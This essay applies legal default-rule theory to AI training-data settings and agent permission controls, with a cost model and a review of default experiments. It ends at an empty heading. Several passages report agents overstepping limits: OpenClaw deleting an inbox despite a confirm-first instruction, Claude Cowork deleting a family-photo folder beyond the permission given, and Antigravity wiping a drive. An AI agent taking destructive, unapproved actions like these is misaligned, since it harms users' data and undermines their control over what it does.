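# Default Rules for AI Training Data and Agent Permissions: Consent and Accountability

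## What a default rule is, and where AI products use one

A default rule applies unless the people concerned choose otherwise. The word "default" comes from computing. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, an article on contract law, recalls that lawyers still had no settled name for the idea in the early 1980s, although courts had long been filling gaps in contracts. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) products rely on default rules particularly when they decide whose data they may use to train a model and what a software agent may do for a user without asking.

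According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train its models on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. This includes the conversations of someone who uses ChatGPT every day and never opens its privacy settings. If the same person types the same questions into a business version at work, also without changing any settings, OpenAI does not train on those conversations unless the organisation opts in.

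Or take a user who connects an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to an email account and types "clean up my inbox". The instruction doesn't say whether the agent may delete messages. The user may want old newsletters deleted, or only moved to a folder. When the agent reaches the first newsletter, it has to delete it, file it, leave it alone, or stop to ask.

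Some rule will govern both cases whether or not anybody wrote one. A chatbot company with no policy on training, for example, still either trains on the chats or does not. In *Contract Law*, Craswell (1998) argues that the law needs rules for whatever the parties left out, because no real contract covers every event. A court could refuse to enforce any contract with a gap in it, but that refusal would itself be a default rule, since it would also determine what the parties owe each other on points they left out. Craswell concludes that default rules are "a logical necessity" and that only their content is open.

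### The vocabulary, and three questions

A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties choose. The legal minimum wage is one example, because an employer cannot pay less even if the worker agrees in writing. AI products have mandatory rules too, often alongside defaults. Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can switch off training on their chats. But if the company's safety classifiers flag a conversation, Anthropic may still use it to improve its internal safety models, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. A rule can also be mandatory for one person and optional for another. On Claude's plans for organisations, the account owner can choose to block all members from using Claude to send email, and no individual member can override that choice.

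When people can change a default, it can be set to either yes or no. Under an opt-out rule silence counts as yes, and under an opt-in rule it counts as no. American telemarketers may call a household's landline until the household puts its number on the do-not-call list, so the calls are opt-out. A shop that sends its newsletter only to customers who ticked an empty box runs an opt-in list. The two terms are easy to confuse, because opting out of one position means opting in to another. Ayres, for example, describes the same households as opting in to do-not-call status. It therefore helps to ask what silence means in each case. By that test, Claude moved from opt-in to opt-out in 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compares the old and new privacy policies. Under the old policy, Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had enabled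 the setting, while under the new one it could do so unless the user had disabled it.

A forced choice has no default. For example, a ticket machine may not print until the buyer presses "single" or "return". Anthropic's policy change came close to a forced choice. It had new users select a preference during sign-up and gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms and decide (Anthropic, 2025). Wheeler still classes the result as opt-out, which seems right given the policy's wording, because a person who gets past the screen without touching the switch has not disabled anything. A screen that everybody must pass is a forced choice only if neither answer is preselected. Even a true forced choice needs a rule for people who will not answer, usually that they cannot continue.

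An altering rule, in Ayres's definition, sets the conditions for replacing a default with a particular alternative. Under American sales law, a sale includes certain warranties by default, and a seller satisfies the altering rule for removing them by writing "as is". Windows keeps files on the disk by default, and deleting one generally takes two clicks, the second to confirm. Altering rules can be obscure. Ayres describes a Thai restaurant that served mild food by default. He and his son repeatedly asked for very spicy food but got a moderate dish, and the server would not tell them which words would have worked. The altering rule for Claude's training switch is a short menu path from the user's name to Settings, then Privacy, then a toggle.

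Ayres also treats contract interpretation as a function, *e* = *f*(*a*, *c*), which takes what the parties did (*a*) and the circumstances (*c*) and returns a legal effect (*e*). A default is the value of *f* when *a* is empty, and an altering rule specifies which *a* yields some other value. The notation adds little to his argument, but it shows why a default is only half specified until someone has settled how parties can opt out of it.

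So whoever makes a rule has three questions to answer, which Ayres asks of contract law and which carry over to software with little change:

1. May people depart from the rule?
2. If they may, where should it start?
3. What must they do to leave it?

Ayres writes that scholars took these up one at a time and neglected the last for decades. Software designers could not neglect it, because they had to build the controls people use to change a default. They also had to decide whether an altering rule could itself be altered. When a user opens an attachment in Microsoft's Outlook, a second window asks for confirmation, with a ticked box marked "always ask". If the user unticks it, opening an attachment takes one click instead of two from then on. Coding agents now offer nearly the same choice when they ask to run a command, since the user can answer yes and tell the agent not to ask again.

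### Training on data, and acting through tools

To train a language model, a company has it predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each attempt to improve the next prediction. OpenAI divides the process into pre-training, which gives the model its general command of language, and post-training, which shapes how it answers, and each may use different data. Only the numbers remain at the end, so Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* fairly describes the mechanism when it says that models "do not store text like a database". This should not completely reassure users, because the same page describes training Claude not to repeat personal data from the training material, which suggests that models can reproduce some of it.

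When a Claude user opts out of the training default, Anthropic stops using their new and stored chats in future training runs. Their data stays in models already trained and in training already under way, so opting out late keeps less of it out of training than opting out at the start.

In an agent, the model still only produces text, but the software around it supplies a list of tools, which are named operations. The model writes a request for one of them with the details filled in, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the listing for the connection between Claude and Google's mail service, names 24 tools, including search_threads, label_thread, trash_thread and send_message. To clean up an inbox, Claude might search for old threads, look at some of them, and then label and trash a series of threads. It could not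 permanently delete a message, because none of the 24 tools does that, and Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* confirms this limit. An agent with a general tool, such as one that runs any command on the computer, has no such limit.

A lecture at UT Austin reduces the design of agent permissions to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? The agent's tool list partly answers the first. For the second, the software can check each requested action before running it, then run it (allow), stop to get the user's decision (ask), or refuse it (never). Labels vary by product. The connectors for Claude have "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has allow, ask and deny rules. A rule of this kind, set before the agent starts, is a standing permission, and a question that interrupts the work is an approval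 prompt.

Rules can conflict, so they need an order of precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and stops at the first match. A more cautious rule therefore overrides a permissive one, even if the permissive one is more specific. For example, if a user denies every command to Amazon's cloud service but separately allows the harmless one that lists files, the listing command stays blocked.

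When a user tells an agent to "clean up my inbox" without specifying which actions need approval, the default depends on the product and the mode. Claude needs explicit approval by default for each action on the user's behalf, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. The exception is Auto mode, where actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. ChatGPT's default setting, "Allow low-risk actions", approves these automatically and may ask about or refuse the rest. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists deleting a record and sending an email among the actions that may need additional review. Users can loosen this default for many actions, but OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" where an action requires additional safety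 review, so on that point the rule is mandatory.

A user can also give an agent an instruction without changing the default rule. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted her inbox while she ran to her computer to stop it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" list of emails and that her real inbox was too large for the same safeguard to hold. Ahmed mentions "compaction", in which agent software condenses the older parts of a long conversation and can drop an instruction. Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the conversation. Anthropic explicitly states that in Claude Code the software enforces the permission rules, while a user's written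 instructions affect only what the model tries to do. Unless the designer has built the software to treat "confirm before acting" as a change to the default, it is closer to a request, though most people would assume it was enough to change the default.

### What a click proves

Companies and courts often want to treat a user's click, or failure to click, as proof that the user knew the rule, agreed to it, and should bear the loss if things go badly. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

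Knowledge of the rule is the easiest thing to assume and the hardest to show. Craswell imagines a buyer who believes that the law will award a large sum if the seller breaks the contract, when it actually awards a small one. The buyer therefore sees no reason to raise the subject of damages. Lawmakers sometimes respond to such mistakes with a penalty default, which disfavours the better-informed party so that it has to speak up. A ChatGPT user who wrongly believes that private chats stay out of training is in the same position as the buyer. An active click is not much better proof that a user knows the rule. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a Claude user presses the thumbs-up button under an answer, the company will store the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The user probably meant to say that the answer was good.

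A user's permission may not cover everything an agent does after receiving it. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the files of a personal computer, to organise his wife's desktop. In his account, quoted by dev.ua, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and he gave it. The agent then deleted something he had not agreed to delete, a folder with 15 years of family photographs, which NDTV numbered at more than 15,000. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that the agent had run a deletion command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. The files were not in the computer's trash, but Apple's support staff helped him restore them from an earlier backup. The accounts do not mention any agreement from his wife, who took the photographs.

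What a user agreed to doesn't always determine who is responsible for the harm an agent causes. A user of Google's coding agent Antigravity, whom the AI Incident Database identifies as Tassos, lost the contents of a whole drive when the agent set out to clear a project's cache. He accepted responsibility for choosing a mode that runs commands without asking, but he held that the responsibility was shared because the tool could issue a catastrophic and irreversible command. Yue had told her agent to ask every time, yet she blamed herself for a "rookie mistake". Neither user's view settles who ought to pay for the damage. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, warned at an industry congress in March 2026 of "accountability laundering", in which a company blames an algorithm for a harm. A company can deflect responsibility in much the same way by pointing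 out that the user clicked to agree.

Anyone setting a default rule usually has to choose the starting setting first, then find out how strongly it keeps people in a setting they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and then set the terms for opting out. These decisions have to work for users' chats, published writing and art, and agent permissions, where either a person or another model may review an agent's actions. The rule-setter then has to deal with changes to the rule, withdrawals of consent, and who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

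## Choosing where the default should start

The usual advice is to set the default to what most people would choose, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. If nine in ten users are happy for a company to train on their chats, an opt-out rule means only the tenth has to look for the setting, while an opt-in rule would make the other nine look for it.

Craswell gives two versions of the argument, both based on the effort and expense of making one's own arrangements. In the first, some contingencies are so unlikely that nobody will bother to write a rule for them. The default then stays in place whatever it is, so people get the best rule only if the default is the best rule. In the second, people could write their own rule, but a default that matches what they want saves them the effort and expense.

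Burton (2016), in *Collapsing Illusions*, argues that there is rarely adequate data on what most people prefer, partly because the value of one contract term depends on the terms around it. In his example, a contract promises a new sailboat of the first quality. The promise sounds valuable until the buyer reads that she must accept the boat whatever its defects, has seven days to report them, can ask only for repair or replacement, and loses the right to sue after thirty days. Survey questions about AI training have the same problem. "May we train on your chats?" could refer to chats that the company strips of names and deletes after a month, or to complete chats that it keeps for years and lets its staff read, and people might well answer differently in each case.

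Different groups may also want different rules, so a rule-setter can tailor the default to each, as OpenAI does with personal and business accounts. But Craswell warns that finer tailoring costs more to draft and tends to produce vague standards, such as what is "reasonable" in the circumstances, which make the rule harder to predict.

### Why an informed party keeps quiet

So far the assumption has been that people leave gaps because filling them takes time. Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, the article that introduced the term "penalty default", pointed out that someone may also leave a gap on purpose. Their argument has four steps:

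1. One party knows something that would make the deal more valuable overall if the other side knew it too.
2. Telling the other side would cost the informed party something, usually a higher price.
3. If the default already suits the informed party, it can get the term it wants and keep its secret by saying nothing. It takes a bigger share of a smaller total.
4. If the informed party dislikes the default, silence becomes expensive. To get a different term it has to propose one, and the proposal gives away what it knew.

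A majoritarian default succeeds when people stay with it, whereas a penalty default succeeds when the informed party leaves.

The standard example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. The owners of a mill in Gloucester sent a broken crankshaft by carrier to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, and the owners sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that a party who breaks a contract owes the losses that arise naturally from the breach, plus any that were "in the contemplation of both parties" when they made the contract. The lost profits fit neither category, because most late deliveries don't shut down a factory and the owners had not made their situation clear. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler, 1999) explains that economists came to see this limit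 as a default. A shipper with a lot at stake can get around it by telling the carrier so in advance and having the carrier agree to cover the loss.

An invented example shows how the rule gets the mill owner to disclose the larger loss at stake. Suppose nine shippers in ten would each lose £10 from a late delivery, and the tenth, a mill owner, would lose £200. Carriers can't tell them apart. They deliver one parcel in 20 late, and competition keeps their prices equal to their costs. For an extra £2 per parcel, they could take special care and deliver only one in 100 late. Negotiating special terms costs a shipper £1 in time.

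Under a default of full compensation, the carrier expects to pay out 50p on an ordinary parcel (£10 divided by 20) and £10 on a mill owner's. The average is £1.45, which it adds to everybody's freight charge. A mill owner who spoke up would pay £2 for special care and £2 to cover the remaining risk, and would spend time worth £1. He therefore keeps quiet, pays £1.45, and collects £200 if the parcel is late. The carrier never learns which parcel needed the care, although £2 of care would have reduced the expected loss by £8.

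If the default covers only the ordinary £10 loss, a mill owner who says nothing pays 50p and bears the other £190 of any loss himself, at an average cost of £9.50. Staying silent therefore costs him £10 in total, £5 more than speaking up, so he speaks up. The ordinary shippers still say nothing and pay 50p.

The result depends on the numbers, however. *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (Schwartz and Scott, 2016) works through a similar shipping example and shows that either default can bring out the information. If negotiating took 50p of a shipper's time instead of £1, ordinary shippers would opt out of the full-compensation rule, since declaring that they had little at stake would save them 95p, and only mill owners would stay silent.

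Sometimes neither party is hiding information, and the default is meant only to make both of them write a term down. American sales law fills in a missing price with a reasonable one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Ayres and Gertner attribute this difference to the expense of a court reconstructing the quantity afterwards, which is far greater than that of the parties stating it themselves. The threat of having no contract makes them state it.

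The carrier in *Hadley* needed to learn something about its customer, whereas a chatbot user needs to learn what the company does. The company has no reason to mention training if the default allows it, but if the default forbids it, the company has to ask, and the user learns from the request that the company trains on chats. Even a user who says yes benefits, because she can then leave a client's name out of her next question. Similarly, Craswell's mistaken buyer can take out enough insurance once she knows the real rule on damages.

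### A cost model

Counting how many people prefer each default ignores how much each person stands to lose, which a small model can include. Suppose a company wants to use people's data, and a share *q* of them would refuse if asked. A refuser loses *h* if the company uses the data anyway. A willing person loses *v* if the company doesn't use their data, perhaps because the product then works less well on the kind of question they ask. Stickiness, *s*, is the share of people who stay at the default among those who would have chosen otherwise if asked. The rest of that group switch, and each loses *c* in time and trouble.

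Under opt-out, willing people are already where they want to be and only refusers bear a cost. A fraction *s* of them stay and lose *h*, and the others pay *c* to leave. Averaged over everybody, the cost per person is:

*q*[*s·h* + (1 − *s*)·*c*]

Under opt-in it is the willing people who start in the wrong place:

(1 − *q*)[*s·v* + (1 − *s*)·*c*]

This example assumes *q* = 0.1, *h* = 2, *v* = 1, *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, though only experiments can supply a real value for *s*. The loss per person is 0.1 × (1.6 + 0.1) = 0.17 under opt-out and 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.81 under opt-in, which strongly favors opt-out, the majoritarian answer.

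Now suppose the people who refuse are discussing an illness or a client's secrets, so *h* is 12. The loss is 0.97 under opt-out and still 0.81 under opt-in, so opt-in is now the better default even though 90% of people are willing. With the other numbers unchanged, the two rules produce equal losses at *h* = 10.

| Case | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers lose little (*h* = 2) | 0.17 | 0.81 |
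| Refusers lose a lot (*h* = 12) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| *h* = 12, and explanation cuts opt-in stickiness to 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.585 |
| Nobody gets stuck (*s* = 0) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last row shows when simple majority rule is right. If everyone who dislikes the default leaves it, *h* and *v* drop out and all that matters is how many people have to make the effort. Majority preference is therefore a good guide when people find the default easy to change, but a poor one when they find it hard.

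If switching takes no effort but people still stay with a default they don't want, *c* drops out instead. Opt-in is then better when *h*/*v* exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 9 in this example. Schwartz and Scott derive the same condition for terms in business contracts. If two-thirds of an industry would gain 100 each from one term, a lawmaker should still choose the other term if the remaining third would gain more than 200 each from it.

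The model also applies to agents. Suppose only one user in a hundred would object to an agent deleting a certain kind of file, but that user would lose 1,000, perhaps because the file was the only copy of the family photographs. With *v*, *s* and *c* as before, the average loss per person is about 8 if the agent may delete by default, and 0.89 if it may delete only after the user says yes. The loss under the cautious default is about nine times smaller, even though almost everyone would have said yes.

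### Who controls the numbers

The calculation treats *s* and *c* as facts about people, but they depend partly on the company, which writes the explanation and decides how many clicks a change takes. In the example, opt-out gives the company data from 98% of people, including the 8% who would refuse but never get round to it as well as the 90% who are willing. Making it easier to opt out can only reduce that figure. The company therefore gains by raising *s* and *c* under opt-out, and regulators have had to deal with companies that obstruct people who try to leave.

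Under opt-in, the company starts with only 18% of people, and it gains by lowering *s* and *c*. If it explains the choice well enough to cut stickiness from 0.8 to 0.3, its share rises to 63% and the cost per person falls from 0.81 to 0.585. This illustrates Ayres and Gertner's argument that a default the company dislikes gives it a reason to tell people what it wants and to make agreeing simple. If opt-out stays as sticky as before, opt-in now has the lower cost whenever *h* is above about 7.2.

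However, the company wants people to agree, and it gets the same data whether or not they understand what they agreed to. Suppose the new prompt is pushy enough that one refuser in five also agrees. At *h* = 12, this adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 12 = 0.24 to the loss under opt-in, bringing it to 0.825, slightly higher than before the new prompt. The case for opt-in therefore depends on how the company is allowed to ask for consent.

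The most important thing the model leaves out is probably the benefit to other people, since a user who allows training may improve the AI for everybody. Suppose each person's data is worth *g* to the others. With *h* = 12 and *s* = 0.8, opt-out becomes the better default again once *g* exceeds 0.2, because it brings in many more people. If explanation has already cut the stickiness of opt-in to 0.3, *g* would have to exceed 1.1, which is more than a willing person loses when the company doesn't use their data. And *g* is unlikely to be constant, because the millionth chat about the same spreadsheet problem improves the AI less than the first.

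The harm can also fall on people mentioned in chats, such as colleagues, patients and children, who never saw a settings page, but *q* and *h* count only users. The model also uses the same *h* for every refuser. It therefore overstates the harm from an opt-out rule if the people with the most to lose are the most likely to opt out, and understates it if they are the least likely to know about the setting.

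A more awkward omission is that many people have no settled preference for a default to match. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar model consumer contracts in which people don't know which term suits them but can find out, with some effort, before choosing. The default then also affects whether they bother to find out. A chatbot user could take longer to work out what training might do to her than to change the setting, so *c* should include the reading as well as the clicks.

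### Do penalty defaults exist, and can anyone design one?

By 2006 the idea was popular enough to attract criticism. *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (Posner, 2006), by the legal scholar Eric Posner, argues that contract law as it stands contains no such rules. It appeared in a symposium on default rules in the *FSU Law Review* (Florida State University), volume 33, number 3. *Hadley* shows why the claim is plausible. In the shipping example, nine customers in ten face only ordinary losses and would choose the cheap, limited cover if a carrier offered them both kinds. A court that simply wanted to give most people what they prefer would have reached the same rule, even without considering how to get mill owners to disclose their circumstances.

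Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that there are penalty defaults and that there should be. He counts as a penalty default any rule that induces parties to reveal private information. His first example is a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so a lender who wants to charge more must say so. Schwartz and Scott object that this definition is too broad, because any default reveals something when a person opts out of it, even one that lawmakers chose because most people like it. They would keep the term for cases where the disclosure helps the parties perform the contract better, as when a carrier takes more care of a parcel after learning that it is urgent.

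The dispute is largely about a definition, and someone setting a default for an AI product can leave it unresolved. Whether courts ever chose a rule to force disclosure is a question of legal history. In a 2003 exchange with Posner, Ayres had already called it a straw man to suppose that leading scholars were trying to predict existing law. Schwartz and Scott's narrower test is still worth using, though. An opt-in rule for training passes it if users learn something they can act on, beyond the fact that there is another box to tick.

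The economist Eric Maskin also objected at the same symposium that parties may be able to draw out the information without any penalty. As Schwartz and Scott describe his solution, carriers promise everyone full compensation and give a small discount to customers who state what a delay would cost them. Every customer is fully covered either way, so none has a reason to withhold the information, and all take the discount. Schwartz and Scott wonder whether this would still work if customers had to spend money or effort to make their statements believable. The solution would be hard to copy for training data in any case, because the company holds the private information there, and a small reward won't persuade it to disclose the truth if that would put users off.

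Schwartz and Scott doubt that lawmakers can know enough to choose the right default. To choose between two versions of a termination clause for a single industry, a drafter needs to know how many firms prefer each, what they gain from it, what they lose under the other, and what it costs them to switch. In their example, two-thirds of the industry prefer the first version, but the better rule changes four times as they add these facts one at a time. A penalty default requires at least as much information, because the drafter also has to predict how the informed party will respond to each possible rule. They conclude that for the bodies that draft American commercial law, workable penalty defaults have been and will remain "a null set".

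That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to AI products. Schwartz and Scott limit their analysis to contracts between businesses and leave out defaults that a company writes into its own terms. A company that sets a default for one product has a much smaller problem than a committee legislating for the whole economy, and it could quickly survey its users, but it lacks a reason to choose the default that is best for them. A regulator has more reason to choose that default but less information about what users want.

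Schwartz and Scott trust courts more than committees because courts get feedback. A judge's default rule survives only while businesses keep leaving the matter out of their contracts. Courts once made sellers liable by default for any damage that a breach of warranty caused. From the 1930s, manufacturers routinely excluded this liability in their contracts, which showed that the default no longer suited them. Consumers' opt-outs are a much weaker signal. If 2% of users opt out of training, it may be that only 2% object, or that 10% object and four-fifths of them never found the setting (the numbers used in the cost model). The company's statistics would look the same in both cases.

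### Early uses for personal data

Legal scholars applied default theory to personal data long before chatbots. Kang (1998), in *Information Privacy in Cyberspace Transactions*, compared two default rules for an online purchase. The first lets the seller use the customer's data however it likes unless the two agree otherwise. The second lets the seller use the data only as far as the transaction requires, so a bookseller could use an address to deliver a book but would need permission to sell a list of what the customer reads.

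Kang preferred the restrictive default because it is easier to correct when it is wrong. A customer who dislikes the permissive rule has to find out what data the seller collects and how it uses them, and then persuade a company that has no interest in bargaining with one person. A seller that dislikes the restrictive rule already knows its own plans and is already in contact with the customer, so it can just ask. In the cost model, *c* is therefore larger under opt-out than under opt-in. That favours opt-in even before *h* is considered, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the first example, where *h* = 2, opt-out would still be the better default if its *c* were ten times as high.

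In *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, Paul Schwartz (2004) noted that companies were already trading in personal information and asked what rules would make the trade acceptable. He would let customers hand over data for a first use but require an opt-in before the company used it for anything else or passed it on to outsiders. The opt-in is meant to press the company, as the better-informed party, to disclose the terms of the trade. He criticised American financial privacy law for letting banks share customer data with outside companies unless the customer objects, because this leaves the work to the less-informed party.

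Schwartz did not think a default would be enough by itself, so his scheme also includes limits on people's power to sign away their data, a right to leave the market later, damages for abuse, and institutions to police the trade. Some of these are mandatory rules, so he relies on the default to inform people and on other law to protect them. Kang and Schwartz both argued from incentives and did not test whether companies would respond to an opt-in rule by explaining more or just by showing more insistent pop-ups.

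### Whether silence is consent

A default can work well on average and still bind people who never agreed to it. In *The Sound of Silence*, Barnett (1992) argues that silence can express consent to a default when the person knows the rule and can easily change it. He compares contract defaults with the margins in a word processor, which stay where the program put them until the writer changes them. A writer who knows about the margins and could easily change them accepts them by leaving them alone.

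People often don't know the default rule because learning every background rule would take more effort than it is worth. Barnett calls such people rationally ignorant. He would set the default to what the less-informed party would ordinarily expect, so that this party's silence matches what they thought they were agreeing to, even if they never read the rule. The better-informed party can still get a different term, but has to raise it. Barnett reaches much the same rule as Ayres and Gertner, but he argues from consent instead of efficiency.

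By Barnett's standard, a ChatGPT user who knows about the training setting and leaves it on has consented. A user who has never opened the privacy settings has not consented to training in particular, unless she would have expected it anyway. Whether users expect training is a factual question, and the answer may be changing as more people hear how companies build these models. If most users came to expect training, an opt-out rule would meet Barnett's standard, but it could still fail the cost model if a minority stood to lose enough.

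The reverse can also happen. Under the cost model, opt-out is the better default when *h* = 2, whether or not anyone knows about the rule. A company could then justify opt-out as the best setting for users overall, but not by claiming that each silent user had agreed.

### When a penalty default fails

A default set against the company will not always get the company to explain itself. The literature on contracts suggests at least eight ways such a default can fail.

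1. The rule-setter penalises the wrong party. Craswell notes that it may not be clear who is better informed. A chatbot company knows more than a casual user about training, but a hospital that buys the same product knows more than the company about what its staff will type into it.

2. The penalty is too mild. A company that can buy enough data elsewhere, or that already has years of old chats, may accept an opt-in default and never ask.

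3. Speaking up gives away too much. Adler points out that in real life losses are uncertain, so a high-risk shipper is someone more likely to suffer a loss of any size. If she asks for extra cover, the carrier learns this and charges her more for ordinary losses too. She may do better to stay silent among the low-risk shippers and go without full protection, even if asking costs nothing. An AI company might likewise collect less data if a request would lead users to ask who reads their chats. Adler did not think this ruled penalty defaults out. After Ayres and Gertner responded, Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, agreed "emphatically" that they can work, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances.

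4. The other side uses the information against whoever revealed it. Schwartz and Scott mention that a buyer who asks for an extensive warranty may look careless, and that a seller with market power can charge more to customers who reveal how much they need the product. A worker who asks her employer to keep her chats out of training might worry about how that looks.

5. Nobody can act on what they learn. Craswell observes that a mass business often cannot adjust its service or its prices to individual customers, so there is little point in making customers describe themselves to it. An explanation of training is equally useless to a user who has no other product to turn to and can't leave the sensitive part out.

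6. People forget. The parties may simply fail to replace the default, and Craswell counts this among the costs, because it leaves them with a rule that the lawmaker never meant them to keep. A small developer that overlooks an opt-in requirement might lose its data or break the rule without informing anybody.

7. The informed party can leave without informing anyone. If one line on page nine of the terms of service counts as an opt-in, the company escapes the penalty and the user learns nothing. The default is then worth no more than the rule for leaving it.

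8. The default is too sticky for the people it was supposed to help. In the cost model a company under opt-in has every reason to explain, but if stickiness stays at 0.8 despite its efforts, 72% of all users are willing people whose data it never gets. They bear most of a penalty that the rule-setter aimed at the company.

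## Measuring how strongly a default holds people

The cost model used an assumed stickiness of 0.8, and its verdict can change with that number. A company can measure the real value by assigning users at random to two groups. One group faces a forced choice about training, and the other gets an opt-out default. Suppose 60% of the first group refuse, while only 9% of the second group switch training off. Because chance made the groups alike, about 60% of the second group would also have refused if asked. Nine in 60 is 15%, so 15% of those who object switched and stickiness is 0.85. In general:

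*s* = 1 − (share who leave the default) ÷ (share who choose otherwise when asked)

For an opt-in default, the comparison is between the share of people who agree when forced to choose and the share who opt in. If 40% agree when asked but only 10% opt in, stickiness is 0.75. The cost model used one value of *s* for both defaults, but in a real product the two values may well differ.

### Why people stay

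Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort. People may also take the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knew what suits most users. And people dislike giving up what they already have, because a loss feels larger than a gain of the same size (psychologists call this loss aversion).

A rule-setter needs to know why users keep a default. A shorter menu path helps users who are put off by effort, but it does little for those who think the company is recommending the setting.

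To test whether people keep a default because switching takes effort, experimenters make switching almost effortless. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. Changing it took one click. When the imagined state enrolled everyone by default, 82% ended up as donors, compared with 42% when it enrolled nobody. With no default, 79% chose to donate. The effort of clicking once can hardly explain a 40-point gap, but people might also have kept the default to avoid the effort of thinking about their own death.

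*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which people had more or less time to decide. A default in favour of the desired behaviour had a clear advantage when time was short, and little or none when people had longer. This suggests that people in a hurry use the default as a shortcut. Loss aversion alone would not predict this difference, since people should presumably still dislike giving things up when they have more time to think.

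People may keep a preselected option because they take it as advice. To test this, an experimenter can tell half the participants that experts chose the option and the other half that it was chosen by coin toss. If fewer people keep the option in the coin-toss group, the difference is the part of the default's effect that comes from advice. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) mentions earlier work in which an option became more popular when it was the status quo, even though the researchers had picked it at random. Advice is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least if the participants knew the option was picked at random.

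Researchers can separate loss aversion from the effect of inaction by offering people something they don't yet have. If a website offers email notices to people who receive none, they lose nothing they already have, whether the box starts ticked or unticked. Any difference in sign-ups between the two versions must then come mostly from what happens when people do nothing. Johnson and colleagues report later experiments in which people favoured what they already had and, separately, the option that needed no action.

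### One click on a web page

Johnson and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on defaults and online privacy. At the end of an online health survey, they asked 277 people whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. When the form had an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2% agreed by ticking it. When the box was marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", 96.3% agreed by leaving it empty.

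The 48-point gap between those two numbers reflects a change in wording as well as in the default, though people often quote it as the effect of the default alone. Two more groups saw the same sentences with the box already ticked, which reversed the default but kept the wording. Agreement was 73.8% for the ticked "Notify me" box and 69.2% for the ticked "Do NOT notify me" box. Changing only the default therefore moved agreement by 26 or 27 points, depending on the sentence, which is a little over half of the gap.

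Johnson and colleagues' second experiment, with 235 people, used "Yes" and "No" buttons and included versions with neither preselected. Under the "Notify me" wording, 59.9% agreed when "No" was preselected, 88.5% when neither was, and 89.2% when "Yes" was. The opt-out default gave almost the same result as a forced choice. The researchers warn against generalising from this, because their participants had just volunteered for a survey and mostly liked the idea of another.

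Two decades later, *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the organ donation experiment and the second privacy experiment with 1,920 Americans. The organ donation effect appeared again but was smaller. Consent was 73.5% under opt-out, 62.5% under opt-in and 69.7% with no default. In the privacy experiment, the default made no overall difference (60.5% agreed under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in), but the wording made a very large difference. Agreement was 91.7% for "Notify me" and 28.9% for "Do NOT notify me".

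Such a large gap probably reflects misreading more than preference. "Yes" to the negative sentence means no emails, so 92% of one group and 71% of the other pressed "Yes" to sentences with opposite meanings. When Chandrashekar and colleagues offered information about organ donation instead, most people pressed "No" to both versions. Many participants seem to have responded to the topic instead of the wording.

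All four experiments had a group with no default, so we can work out how sticky the opt-in default was in each. For the privacy experiments, the table uses only the clearer "Notify me" wording.

| Experiment | Agreed with no default | Agreed under opt-in | Stickiness of opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein | 79% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Organ donation, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 69.7% | 62.5% | 0.10 |
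| Survey notices, Johnson and colleagues | 88.5% | 59.9% | 0.32 |
| Survey notices, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 93.4% | 88.6% | 0.05 |

The newer values deserve more weight because the original privacy experiment had only about 39 people in each group. The later participants may also have had firmer preferences. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do surveys for money, so they probably welcomed a notice about another survey.

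All four values are far below 0.8. In the cost model's case where refusers lose 12, a stickiness of 0.1 brings the cost per person to 0.165 under opt-out and 0.495 under opt-in, so opt-out becomes the better default again. But everyone in these experiments was shown the question. A value near 0.8 is much more believable for chatbot users who never open the privacy page.

### Real money and longer periods

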